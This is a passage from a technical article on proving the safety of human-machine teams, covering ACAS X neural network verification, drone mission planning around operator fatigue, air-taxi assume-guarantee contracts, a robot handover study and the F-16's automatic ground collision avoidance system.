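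These results show that the design tolerates one kind of error in the human model, but they do not validate the model itself. The researchers chose the probability of 1/6 to match the standard average delay instead of estimating it from recordings. That probability implies that only about 5% of pilots fail to respond within 15 seconds. In the American data the figure was 38% even without parallel approaches, although many of those pilots may have been able to ignore the advisory safely. The simulations also left out sensor errors.

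### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

The other remedy is to remove the delay. Since 2009 Airbus has offered an autopilot mode, first on the A380, that flies TCAS advisories automatically. The pilots watch the manoeuvre and, unlike in systems that override the pilot, can disconnect the autopilot at any time. With an immediate response, the vertical separation in the level encounter would be 586 feet instead of 461, and the simplest version of the theorem, which has no delay, would be realistic.

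When the autopilot flies the advisory, the safety argument depends on the autopilot being on and the pilots leaving it on unless the advisory is wrong. At Überlingen, such an autopilot would have started the Tupolev's climb, but the crew could still have disconnected it to obey the controller. Automatic flight also removes the few seconds in which a pilot might notice that an advisory makes no sense, so an error in the altitude data can lead directly to a manoeuvre.

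### Replacing the table with neural networks

A version of ACAS X for drones, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns. Its score table takes up about two gigabytes, a lot for certified avionics. In 2016 researchers including Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer trained neural networks to approximate the table in a few megabytes. A network accepts any combination of distances, angles and speeds, so nobody can check its outputs one by one.

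In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an algorithm for proving properties of neural networks, and tested it on 45 networks made for ACAS Xu. Each has 300 internal units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Once each unit's state is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Reluplex starts solving the equations without fixing the states and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, which avoids most of the combinations.

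One property was that a network never rates "clear of conflict" as the best choice when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, within specified ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved this for nearly all the networks. It found inputs that violated some other properties, and it ran out of time checking at least one. Each proof covers every input in the stated ranges but concerns only a single decision. Showing that a whole encounter ends safely also requires a model of how the aircraft move and how quickly the drone or its remote pilot acts on the advice.

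The evidence for the original table would also apply to a network that always gave the same advice. A safety net can ensure this agreement by keeping parts of the table on board and using them wherever the network might disagree. Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed such a hybrid for ACAS Xu in 2021. The simplest safety net compares the network with the table at every grid point and stores the table's answer where they differ. The combined system then agrees with the table at all grid points, and a computer can confirm this by checking each one.

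Aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. Suppose the table has neighbouring entries for an intruder 1,000 and 1,100 feet away, and the network matches the table by advising a left turn at both. The network could still advise a right turn at 1,050 feet, and no check of the grid points would reveal it. Showing that the two agree everywhere requires a proof for each whole cell between neighbouring grid points, for example that the network never gives advice there that the table does not give at one of the cell's corners. Where the proof fails or takes too long, the safety net has to cover the whole cell, which uses up some of the memory the network was supposed to save.

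How much such a proof would count toward certification depends on how regulators treat machine learning. Even complete agreement with the table would carry over its weaknesses, including any unsafe advisories and its designers' assumptions about how pilots respond.

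## Drone surveillance: planning a mission around an operator's workload

The designers of an early version of ACAS X assumed that the pilot had a fixed chance of responding in each second, and used a solver to find the best advisories for such a pilot. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) used the same kind of calculation to plan a whole mission around an operator who gets tired. They planned routes for a simulated drone that watches a road network while the operator steers its camera from the ground.

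The drone has to photograph targets at up to six waypoints. Some of the routes between them pass through restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone. Missions like this normally need at least two people, one to fly the drone and one to work the sensor. Here the drone does most of the flying and a single operator steers the sensor. If an image is poor, the operator has the drone circle the waypoint and photographs the target again. The operator also chooses the drone's next road at three of the waypoints, called checkpoints, and the drone chooses everywhere else.

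### Turning the operator into probabilities

Feng and colleagues assign a probability to each thing an operator may do, which the task models that Bolton and his colleagues used for the radiation machine do not. For each image, the operator's workload is equally likely to be low or high. The operator gets a good image with a probability that depends on the workload, for example 0.9 when it is low and 0.8 when it is high. A counter tracks the images handled since the mission began, and when it reaches a threshold, say ten, the model multiplies both probabilities of a good image by a fatigue factor such as 0.7. At a checkpoint, the operator picks each road with a fixed probability.

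A state of the combined model records where the drone is, which waypoints it has visited, the operator's workload, the counter and whether the last image was good. The drone alone can be in 63 places: six waypoints, eight directions of approach to each, and nine points along the roads. The combined model has about 60,000 states. PRISM, the probabilistic model checker the researchers used, could handle up to ten billion. Because the operator's behaviour is random and the drone's choice of road is free, the model is a Markov decision process. A plan specifies which road the drone takes in every state.

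The model leaves out the most worrying errors, in which the operator accepts a poor image or overlooks a target in a good one. The modelled operator always recognises a poor image and asks for another, so inaccuracy only adds time, at 10 units per extra circle.

### Finding the best plan

A smaller example, in which mistakes do count, shows how the solver works. Suppose an operator classifies images correctly 90% of the time when fresh, but only 70% of the time after two in a row. The probability of getting four in a row right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.40. If the drone circles for two minutes after the second image, and this rest fully refreshes the operator, the probability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

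To find the best moment for the rest, the solver calculates for each state *s* the highest probability of success that any plan can achieve from there:

*P*(*s*) = maxₐ Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *P*(*s*′)

The actions *a* are "rest" and "next image", and *T* is the transition probability, as in the ACAS X formula. *P* is 1 once all four images are right and 0 after any mistake. Suppose there is time for only one rest. After the second image, resting gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of getting the remaining two right, while carrying on gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. After the first image, resting gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57 of getting the remaining three right, while taking the second image and then resting gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. The best plan is therefore to rest after the second image.

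The example has no loops, but the drone can return to an earlier waypoint. For models with loops, the solver repeats the update for all states until the values almost stop changing. The values approach the true maximum from below, but they may still be far from it when the changes become small. An analyst who wants to use the result in a safety case should also run a version that starts above the true maximum and comes down, so that the true value lies between the two results.

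Because the drone can keep trying, it can eventually finish the mission with probability 1 as long as the operator has some chance of choosing every road. Feng and colleagues therefore calculated the shortest expected time to finish, counting 60 time units for each road segment. The probability of finishing before a deadline would probably be more useful to a commander, but the model's state would then have to include the time already used.

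Missions took longer when the operator was less accurate or tired more easily. Fatigue seemed to matter less than basic accuracy, and the operator's choice of roads mattered most. Much of this follows from the durations in the model. An operator with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 averages 0.85 and needs about 1.18 images per waypoint, which adds about 2 time units of circling. A fatigue factor of 0.7 lowers the average accuracy to about 0.6 and raises the delay to about 7 units. One extra road segment adds 60 units. If circling took as long as flying a segment, fatigue would matter much more.

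The best plan also depends on the operator. In one mission, the drone had to visit three waypoints using as little fuel as possible. With an operator who always avoids restricted zones, the best plan used 8 units of fuel. With an operator who tends to choose risky roads, the best plan visited the waypoints in a different order and used only 5 units, but the drone flew through a restricted zone. The objective counted only fuel, so the operator's bad habit made a lower-fuel plan possible.

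### Trading time against restricted zones

A planner who wants to finish quickly and avoid restricted zones can use a Pareto curve, which shows the plans that cannot improve on one objective without doing worse on the other. For the same three waypoints and accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, the fastest plan took about 400 time units on average, with an expected 0.75 visits to restricted zones. Avoiding the zones altogether raised the expected time to at least 1,040 units.

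One way to calculate such a curve is to assign each visit a penalty in time units, find the plan with the lowest total of mission time and penalties, and repeat this with other penalties. If these two plans were the only ones, the longer one would become better once the penalty per visit exceeded 640/0.75, or about 850 time units, which is about the time it takes to fly 14 road segments. In the system that Feng and colleagues propose, the operator picks a point on the curve and the software produces the corresponding plan.

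The points on the curve are averages, so a single flight may not match them. For example, tossing a coin before take-off to choose between the two plans gives an average of 720 time units and 0.375 visits, although each flight follows only one plan. An average of 0.75 visits could mean one visit on three flights in four, or three visits on one flight in four. An authority that wants to limit the chance of entering a zone would need that probability, which PRISM can also calculate.

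### When nobody knows what the operator will choose

Fixed probabilities for the operator's choice of road are hard to justify, because operators may redirect a drone for reasons that nobody foresaw. Feng and colleagues therefore built a second model, in which the operator's choices of road and angle have no probabilities. This makes it a stochastic game, where two players control some of the choices and chance decides the rest. In the drone's states the solver still takes the action that is best for the mission. In the operator's states it takes the worst:

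*P*(*s*) = minₐ Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *P*(*s*′)

Kwiatkowska et al. describe PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM that finds plans for such games. It guarantees a plan's performance whatever the other player does.

If the operator may do anything, the drone may never finish its mission, because the worst operator would send it round in circles. Feng and colleagues therefore assume that at each checkpoint the operator lets the drone choose the road with a certain probability. They argue that this delegation probability is easier to measure than a preference for particular roads, because it does not depend on the map. Missions were faster when the operator delegated more. For an operator who never delegates, they report an expected time of about 3,500 units, compared with a few hundred with fixed probabilities. The higher figure is hard to interpret, because on their map such an operator could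 keep the drone away from one of the three waypoints forever, which would make the expected time infinite.

Anyone can inspect both models, since PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* includes their code. In the game file on the PRISM website, when the operator is tired and has a high workload, both outcomes of the random draw lead to a good image, so the operator never fails in the situation where failure should be most likely. This looks like a slip, since the second outcome leads to a poor image in the other model. It is unclear whether the published results came from this version of the game. PRISM-games would calculate correctly with either version, but it cannot check whether a model matches what the modeller intended. A simple extra query would expose the slip by showing that a tired operator with a high workload has zero probability of getting a poor image.

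### Where the numbers came from

Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators, so they used numbers they call "fictional", chosen to follow general trends in human-factors research. One study they cite found that people's response rate on a monitoring task began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70% to 80% of its initial level. That makes a fatigue factor of 0.7 plausible, but the study measured fatigue by time, whereas the model counts images. Feng and colleagues suggest that training logs could supply better numbers.

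Measured accuracies would also be uncertain. Suppose the 90% and 70% in the four-image example each come from a test with 100 images. The 95% confidence intervals are then roughly 84% to 96% for the fresh operator and 61% to 79% for the tired one. The probability of four correct answers is between 0.26 and 0.58 without a rest, and between 0.50 and 0.85 with one. Resting is still better for every combination of values in the two intervals, because the lowest fresh accuracy is above the highest tired one. The tests are therefore good enough to choose the plan with a rest, but not to show that it succeeds at least 60% of the time.

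A solver can handle intervals by assuming the worst value in each one, which turns the problem back into a game, but against an opponent with limited options. Feng and colleagues propose a similar approach for the choice of roads, using an "admissible operating region", the set of probability distributions that the operator's choices may follow. A region with a single point gives the original Markov decision process, and a region that contains every distribution gives the unrestricted game. A larger region covers more operators but gives a weaker guarantee. They suggest finding the corner of the region that limits the mission most, then collecting data on whether operators behave that way. This is a sensible way to decide what to measure first, though the guarantee still fails if an operator's behaviour falls outside the region.

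### Whether fatigue follows recent work

The probability of four correct answers rises from 0.40 to 0.66 only if the operator's fatigue comes from the previous two images and disappears after two minutes. If the rest restores accuracy only to 80%, the probability is 0.52. If fatigue builds up over the whole shift, the probability stays at 0.40 and the two minutes are wasted.

Feng and colleagues' model assumes that fatigue builds up in this way. Its fatigue counter never goes down, so neither a rest nor a long quiet flight restores the operator's accuracy. The route doesn't affect workload either, because the model draws a new workload level at random for each image. A planner using this model can limit the operator's fatigue only by reducing the number of images, and would never find the plan in which the operator rests after the second image.

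Recent evidence suggests that workload depends on what came just before. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload. Compared with when the swarm's size had not changed, they generally rated their workload the same or higher when it had just shrunk by two drones, and the same or lower when it had just grown by two. These differences faded after changes of eight drones or more, perhaps because a large change makes people start afresh.

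A Markov model can represent this by adding the previous workload to the state, which does not make the model much larger. The accuracy results are harder to represent. Small changes in swarm size affected workload ratings but barely affected accuracy. After large changes, the differences in workload ratings disappeared, but accuracy fell when the swarm grew and rose when it shrank. A model that calculates accuracy from workload would get both cases wrong. The study is small and covers only monitoring. Hunt and colleagues note that real supervisors would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

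Feng's model also assumes that operators are at least as accurate under a low workload as under a high one. Wang and Pinto cite evidence that performance can also get worse when workload is low. They also describe the leading theory of workload, that people have separate mental resources for seeing, hearing, spatial reasoning and language, and that performance drops when a task overloads any one of them. On that theory, a second video feed could harm an operator's image work more than an equally demanding radio call, and a model with only two workload levels cannot represent the difference.

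### One supervisor, many vehicles

These questions matter more when one person supervises many vehicles. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied field exercises that the defence research agency DARPA ran at US Army urban training sites. According to The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, the swarm commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the last exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, they also wore sensors, and an algorithm estimated their workload from the data.

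IEEE Spectrum reports that commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time in one particularly demanding multiday experiment. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that the workload estimates crossed the overload threshold frequently, but for only a few minutes at a time, and that the commander still completed the missions. This is evidence that one trained person can do the job. But a planner could not assume a 3% chance that the commander is overloaded when a vehicle needs a decision, because the same events, such as several vehicles failing at once, may both overload the commander and create the need for a decision.

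*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US company MSBAI, describes a simulator that can run teams of 200 aircraft. In the design, a supervisor sets the goals and limits while software on each aircraft handles the flying. The reported tests measured only the aircraft and the software, so they do not show whether a person could keep up. A simulated mission succeeded if at least half of the team's aircraft reached the target area. Between two stages of training, the success rate rose from 56% to 70%, but the share of missions with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%.

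Grosvenor and colleagues explain that the controller penalizes insufficient separation between aircraft instead of treating separation as "a verified constraint". It can therefore allow a collision if the rest of the mission goes well enough, just as it can allow entry into a restricted zone for a penalty in time units. They say that separation would have to become a hard limit, with an independent check, before this application met the same verification standard as their others. They also list the lack of a validated aircraft model as a gap. Under current US civil rules, one person may not fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver.

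## An air-taxi crew and a robot co-worker: proving a team safe from assumptions about its members

Feng and colleagues could search the drone and its operator as one model because the combination had only about 60,000 states. A larger team can have far too many states to search this way. Engineers can avoid the combined search by specifying how each member must behave, then proving that the team is safe if every member meets its specification. Researchers did this for an air-taxi pilot and a software copilot, but they had to assume that the pilot would behave as specified. A study of a robot that hands parts to people shows what can happen to such an assumption when volunteers take part.

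### Promises between the members of a team

Under an assume-guarantee contract, a component guarantees certain behaviour as long as its assumptions about the other components hold. A tool checks that each component's assumptions follow from what the others guarantee, and that all the guarantees together imply the safety requirement. Engineers must then show separately that each component meets its guarantee.

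Five components with a hundred states each can have ten billion combined states, but checking the components one at a time involves only 500. The contracts still need a joint check, which is usually much smaller than checking the full system because contracts leave out each component's inner workings.

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) applied this to an air taxi in a project for NASA. They described the pilot, the assistant and the sensors in AADL, a standard language for describing a system's components and their connections. They wrote the contracts in AGREE, an extension of AADL that passes them to a model checker. Stewart, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering* that AGREE can work upwards through a system level by level, using only the contracts of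 the level below, so it can handle much larger systems than it could by checking everything at once.

### From crew practice to a contract

The simulated air taxi, an AW609 tiltrotor, gets its position from GPS, a laser scanner and an inertial unit. Tall buildings can make GPS unreliable. The assistant compares the three positions and classifies a sensor as reliable if its position roughly matches at least one of the others. When the assistant finds a sensor unreliable, it alerts the pilot, who agrees or disagrees.

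Bhattacharyya and colleagues took the division of authority from crew resource management, the training that teaches airline crews to work together. A crew member who passes on information waits for an acknowledgement, and the pilot in command listens to the others but makes the final decision. They therefore required that if the assistant reports that the sensor in use is unreliable and the pilot disagrees, the aircraft keeps using that sensor.

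The assistant's contract is a little stricter. It keeps the current sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable one is available. The pilot's contract is to answer "agree" or "disagree" exactly one step of the model after the assistant reports a sensor unreliable. From the contracts, AGREE proved nine properties of the team. According to one of them, an unreliable sensor can be in use only if

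- the pilot disagreed with the assistant,
- the sensor has only just become unreliable, or
- no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

Suppose the sensor in use was already unreliable one step ago, and another sensor was reliable then. The pilot's contract guarantees that the pilot has now answered. If the answer had been "agree", the assistant would have switched to the reliable sensor, so the answer must have been "disagree".

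If the pilot says nothing, the argument fails, because the assistant keeps the unreliable sensor even though nobody decided it should. Of the nine properties, only this one and "the operator responds to unreliable sensor alerts", which restates the pilot's contract, need the pilot to answer. Some of the others follow from how the assistant compares the sensors. Others begin with "if the operator agrees" or "if the operator disagrees" and hold automatically when the pilot doesn't answer.

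The contract requires the pilot to answer, but not to answer correctly. A pilot who pressed "disagree" at every alert would satisfy the contract even while flying on a false GPS position. The proof therefore concerns who decides and doesn't show that the aircraft's position data is correct.

### What was proved about the assistant

The assistant must also satisfy its contract. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote the assistant in Soar, a cognitive architecture whose programs consist of if-then rules. As *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) points out, Soar lacks a formal definition, so automated verification tools cannot read its programs directly. The researchers therefore built a translator that turns the rules into a state machine for nuXmv, a model checker that can also handle real numbers.

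One rule, for example, proposes the take-off action if the aircraft is in its take-off phase, it is in vertical flight, and the throttle is below 0.9. In the translation, the variable for the current action changes to "takeoff" when all these conditions hold, and otherwise keeps its value. Like Soar, the state machine alternates between finding a rule whose conditions hold and applying it.

nuXmv confirmed that the translated assistant does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. This was one of 24 queries about the sensor scenario. Another 26 covered an aborted landing, in which a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad and the assistant suggests somewhere else to land.

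The property that nuXmv checked matches the AGREE contract only in intent. The researchers had developed the assistant and the architecture model in parallel, and the Soar assistant did not represent a recommended sensor or check that a sensor was reliable before switching to it. The contract guarantees this reliability check, and the team proof depends on it. Both proofs could therefore be correct without together forming a proof about the actual team. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose building the assistant from the contracts and keeping the two consistent.

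The nuXmv results also depend on a description of how the aircraft and its sensors behave. Without it, the checker produced cases such as full throttle with the altitude stuck at zero, which the analyst can safely exclude. In another case, the sensors failed but returned to normal before the assistant diagnosed the fault. That could plausibly happen to a GPS receiver passing a gap between buildings, so excluding it is harder to defend.

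The whole process revealed nine errors: five in the assistant's design, two in the translation, one in the assistant's requirements and one in the pilot's. One pair of rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, which let the throttle exceed its maximum. The assistant also had no response to the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", because a different program handled those replies. The error in the pilot's requirements was that the modelled pilot chose a landing site one step too late. Correcting this in the model is easy, but it does not change how quickly real pilots choose.

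The most dangerous error for anyone relying on the proofs came from the translator, which gave some variables the wrong type. As a result, the checker confirmed properties it should have rejected. The researchers noticed because the proofs succeeded suspiciously quickly. Adding a few known-false properties to every set of queries would catch this kind of error more reliably.

| Statement | Support in the study |
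|---|---|
| The assistant changes sensors only after a fault and the pilot's agreement | Proved for the translated rules and the modelled aircraft |
| The assistant switches only to a reliable sensor | Promised in the contract but missing from the rules |
| The pilot answers every alert one step later | Assumed |
| The pilot judges the sensor correctly | Neither proved nor assumed |

### A robot that hands over a table leg

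In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) compared a formal model with a simulation and with experiments involving people. Their robot, BERT 2, has a humanoid upper body and helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person confirms, looks at the leg and pulls gently. The robot lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling.

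Webster and colleagues used three methods to examine one requirement, that at least 95% of handovers should succeed if the robot is to work in a factory, or at least 60% if it is only a research prototype.

The first analysis used PRISM, the probabilistic model checker from the drone study. The modelled person never loses interest and always looks, holds and pulls correctly. Each sensor is right 95% of the time, a figure that was a guess. The calculated success rate was 99.9995%.

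The simulation ran the robot's real control code in a three-dimensional world with simulated physics and a simplified human head and hand. Only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mainly because the robot dropped the leg.

In the physical trials, ten volunteers each attempted ten handovers, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. Eight volunteers worked in or studied robotics. All ten had practised until they succeeded three times in a row, and the researchers had told them to try to complete the task. The results therefore represent people who know the robot and want it to work.

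The researchers then adjusted the simulation and the formal model to reflect what they had learned.

| Evidence | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| Formal model with guessed sensor accuracy | 99.9995% |
| First simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Trials with volunteers | 88 of 100 |
| Simulation adjusted to the trials | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Formal model with sensor failure rates from the trials | 99.9995% |
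| The same model with one reading per sensor and handover | 90.0% |
| With dropped legs added | 88.2% |
| With a software crash added | 88.0% |

If the 100 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 80% to 93%. The robot would then meet the research target but miss the factory target. Four volunteers never failed and one failed four times, so the trials may not have been fully independent. Webster and colleagues found no significant effect of experience or practice, but with ten people they could have detected only a large effect.

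### What the disagreements revealed

The first formal model left out the possibility that the robot could drop the leg, and the robot in the first simulation dropped it far too often, partly because the researchers had left some physical properties at default values. When they had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times, it dropped the leg three times.

Seven of the twelve failures in the trials happened because the robot did not register the person's pull. The recordings showed that the volunteers had pulled more gently in these handovers than in others. The simulated person had always pulled with a force of at least 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. The researchers could not recover the real forces from their data, so they lowered the minimum by trial and error until, at 1 newton, the simulation failed about as often as the robot had. The volunteers had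 followed the procedure, which called for a gentle pull, but the designers had expected a gentle pull to be stronger.

The formal model contained a different mistake. When Webster and colleagues replaced the guessed sensor accuracy with the failure rates from the trials, the result stayed at 99.9995%. They had measured how often a sensor failed in a whole handover, but the model applied that rate to every reading, and the modelled robot could keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds. With the original guess, the probability that all three sensors are right is 0.95³, or about 86%. With six independent attempts, the robot would fail less than once in 100,000 handovers. But a person who pulls too gently will probably keep doing so, and more readings won't help.

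Allowing each sensor only one reading per handover lowered the success rate to 0.929 × 0.969, or 90.0%. Multiplying by 0.98 for dropped legs and 0.998 for the crash gave 88.0%.

Webster and colleagues consider the trial result more trustworthy because the three methods now agree. The agreement does suggest that they found the main causes of failure and combined them correctly. But they calculated the final formal result from failure rates taken almost entirely from the trials, so it was bound to come out near 88%, and they had tuned the simulation to the same trials. Neither the formal result nor the simulation provides independent evidence about future handovers. A stronger test would be to predict the success rate for people who had never practised, and then run trials with them.

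In one of the simulation's 500 runs, the robot's control program crashed because the software that plans its movements did not respond in time, which had not happened in the trials. Nobody knows whether the real robot would crash this way, but 100 trials could easily miss a fault that occurs once in 500 runs.

### The safety requirement that nobody tested

The robot must also not hand over the leg if the person is not ready. PRISM calculated a probability of 1 that this requirement would be met, and it was met in all 53 simulation runs that tested it. The trials never tested it, because every volunteer was always ready.

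The formal result means little. In the model, the person always did the right thing and the sensors never wrongly reported a person as ready. The researchers had set that error rate to zero because the trials had produced no such errors, but the trials could not have produced any, since they included no unready person to misjudge. A sensor error could not show up as a violation in the simulation either, because "ready" was defined there as the robot's sensors reporting the person as ready. Webster and colleagues noticed the problem with this definition and wrote that the check would have to change.

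The reverse was true of two speed requirements, which the formal model could not address because it contained no distances or speeds. The first requires the robot's hand to move more slowly than 250 millimetres per second when the robot is within 10 centimetres of a person. The simulated person never came that close, but the volunteers did, and the robot kept to the limit in all 90 trials that tested it. The second limits the robot's speed at the start of each task, and the robot broke it in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulation runs.

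### Using trials to test contracts

A contract makes a vague expectation of the pilot measurable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest validating the pilot's contract with people in a simulator, though they report no such measurements. Researchers could, for example, make the GPS fail during a busy approach and count how many pilots answer the alert in time. They would first have to decide how many seconds a step lasts, because the published contract gives no time limit. The display can also enforce some of the contract's promises, for example by greying out the "abort landing" button except during landing so that the pilot cannot press it at the wrong time.

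However, contracts contain only the promises somebody thought of. An engineer writing one for the handover would probably have included "the person pulls on the leg" but left out how hard. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 sources. They argue that current requirements focus on technical correctness and do not adequately cover the aspects of teamwork that matter for safety. Their categories, which include monitoring each team member's condition and recovering from failures, could help engineers find missing promises.

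Trials can reveal promises that nobody wrote down, but only for the task and people they include. Farrell and colleagues list extending Webster's approach beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem. They also describe a robot arm for capturing space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation until hardware tests exposed its physical limits. For air taxis, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that ensuring the safety of new divisions of work between people and machines requires a body of reproducible research.

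### If the pilot answers only 95% of the time

In the handover trials, people pulled firmly enough in 91 of the 98 handovers (93%) in which the robot had not dropped the leg. Suppose the air-taxi pilot keeps the contract about equally well and answers 95% of alerts. The theorem assumes that the pilot always answers, so it no longer strictly applies. The seven properties that do not need an answer still hold if the assistant keeps its own contract. The property about unreliable sensors can now fail, but only after an alert that the pilot missed, so after at most 5% of alerts.

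If a pilot has a 95% chance of catching each alert and misses are independent, the chance of catching 14 in a row is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, so the pilot is more likely than not to miss at least one.

Whether a miss matters depends on how long it lasts. The contract requires an answer at every step while the sensor is unreliable. A pilot busy with a difficult approach may miss three steps in a row for the same reason. If the misses were independent, each with probability 5%, this would happen only once in 8,000 cases. Assuming independence would repeat the mistake in the first handover model, where extra readings made failure seem almost impossible.

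The number also matters for certification. Suppose that flying on an unreliable position without noticing is a hazardous failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour on the FAA's scale for large aeroplanes. If every missed alert led to this condition, alerts could occur at most once in 500,000 flight hours. GPS trouble between tall buildings would be far more common. With one alert every 100 hours, the condition would occur at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 5,000 times the limit. Many missed alerts would presumably be harmless, but the manufacturer would need evidence that nearly all of them were.

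Stewart and colleagues' method, AMASE, can add such failures to the contract model. The analyst specifies how a component can fail, and the tool lists the smallest combinations of failures that violate a property, or checks whether the property still holds under every combination above a chosen probability. The analyst could include a silent pilot as one of these failures, with a probability of 0.05. The analyst can also link failures that share a cause, but someone would have to measure how much more often pilots miss alerts when the GPS fails in a crowded street. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the air-taxi team later used AMASE to analyse delayed pilot responses. The team also let the assistant learn how early each pilot wanted to be warned about a doubtful sensor, and proved the requirements again for the new version.

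The designers could also change the assistant to depend less on the pilot. If it switched to a reliable sensor whenever the pilot did not answer, the property about unreliable sensors would hold without a reply, and a pilot who disagreed could still keep the old sensor. But the assistant would no longer wait for the acknowledgement that crew practice requires, and a false alert could make it abandon a good sensor while the pilot was busy.

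## Automatic ground collision avoidance: a simple protector over a pilot or an unproven controller

Unlike the air-taxi assistant, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts without waiting for the pilot to agree. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, flies one simple manoeuvre and hands control back.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 *g* over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice told him to pull up and his instructor shouted over the radio, but he was unconscious and could not respond. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright, pulled the nose up and ended the dive less than 3,000 feet above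 the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

### Predicting the recovery

While the pilot flies, the computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately began a recovery by rolling to wings level and then pulling 5 *g*. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain, with the terrain heights raised by a safety buffer. A pilot can dive straight at a mountain as long as the predicted path stays above the buffered terrain. Once the path touches it, Auto GCAS starts the recovery and keeps control until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground.

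Suppose the aircraft is in a 30-degree dive at 800 feet per second with its wings level. In a 5 *g* pull, gravity cancels roughly 1 *g*, which leaves 4 *g* to bend the path upwards. If the speed stays constant, the path is part of a circle with radius

*r* = *v*²/4*g* = 800²/128.8 ≈ 4,970 feet,

and the height lost before the aircraft is level is

*r* × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 670 feet.

The aircraft loses another 800 × sin 30° = 400 feet for each second of delay. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses about 1,070 feet in total. In a 60-degree dive, the pull alone takes about 2,480 feet.

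To decide how late the recovery should start, the designers used a measure called time available, the number of seconds the system could wait before the recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from the pilots' choices that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the 30-degree dive, that means starting the pull between 1,270 and 670 feet above the ground.

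*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) uses the stricter condition that at least one control must reach its limit before the aircraft is closest to the ground. If a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough, the system could have waited longer.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority.

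| Priority | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | Stay off during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a supporting system has failed; let the pilot interrupt a recovery |
| 2 | Do not interfere | Stay off during landing; let the pilot choose the level of protection or turn the system off |
| 3 | Prevent collisions | Recover when the predicted path meets the buffered terrain; stop once the aircraft will clear it |

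The order suits a collision-avoidance system because on nearly every flight there is no collision to prevent, and the system can only interfere with the pilot. Air Combat Command reports that more than 600 F-16s had the software by 2016. The latest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014.

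As an example with invented figures, suppose pilots would otherwise fly into the ground once in a million flight hours, and the system misses 2% of these cases. Those misses leave a crash risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the system also starts a false recovery once in 10,000 hours, and one false recovery in a thousand causes a crash, that adds 10⁻⁷ per hour, five times as much. The system still cuts the total risk by almost nine tenths, but false recoveries account for most of the remaining risk.

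The count of saves depends on judgment, because the Air Force Safety Center has to decide in each possible case whether the pilot would have recovered alone. Each review can take up to three months, according to Asia Times. The laboratory says that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16's fatal terrain crashes. The count of saves cannot confirm that figure, because it leaves out any aircraft that crashed despite having the system.

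### A monitor, a backup and a switching rule

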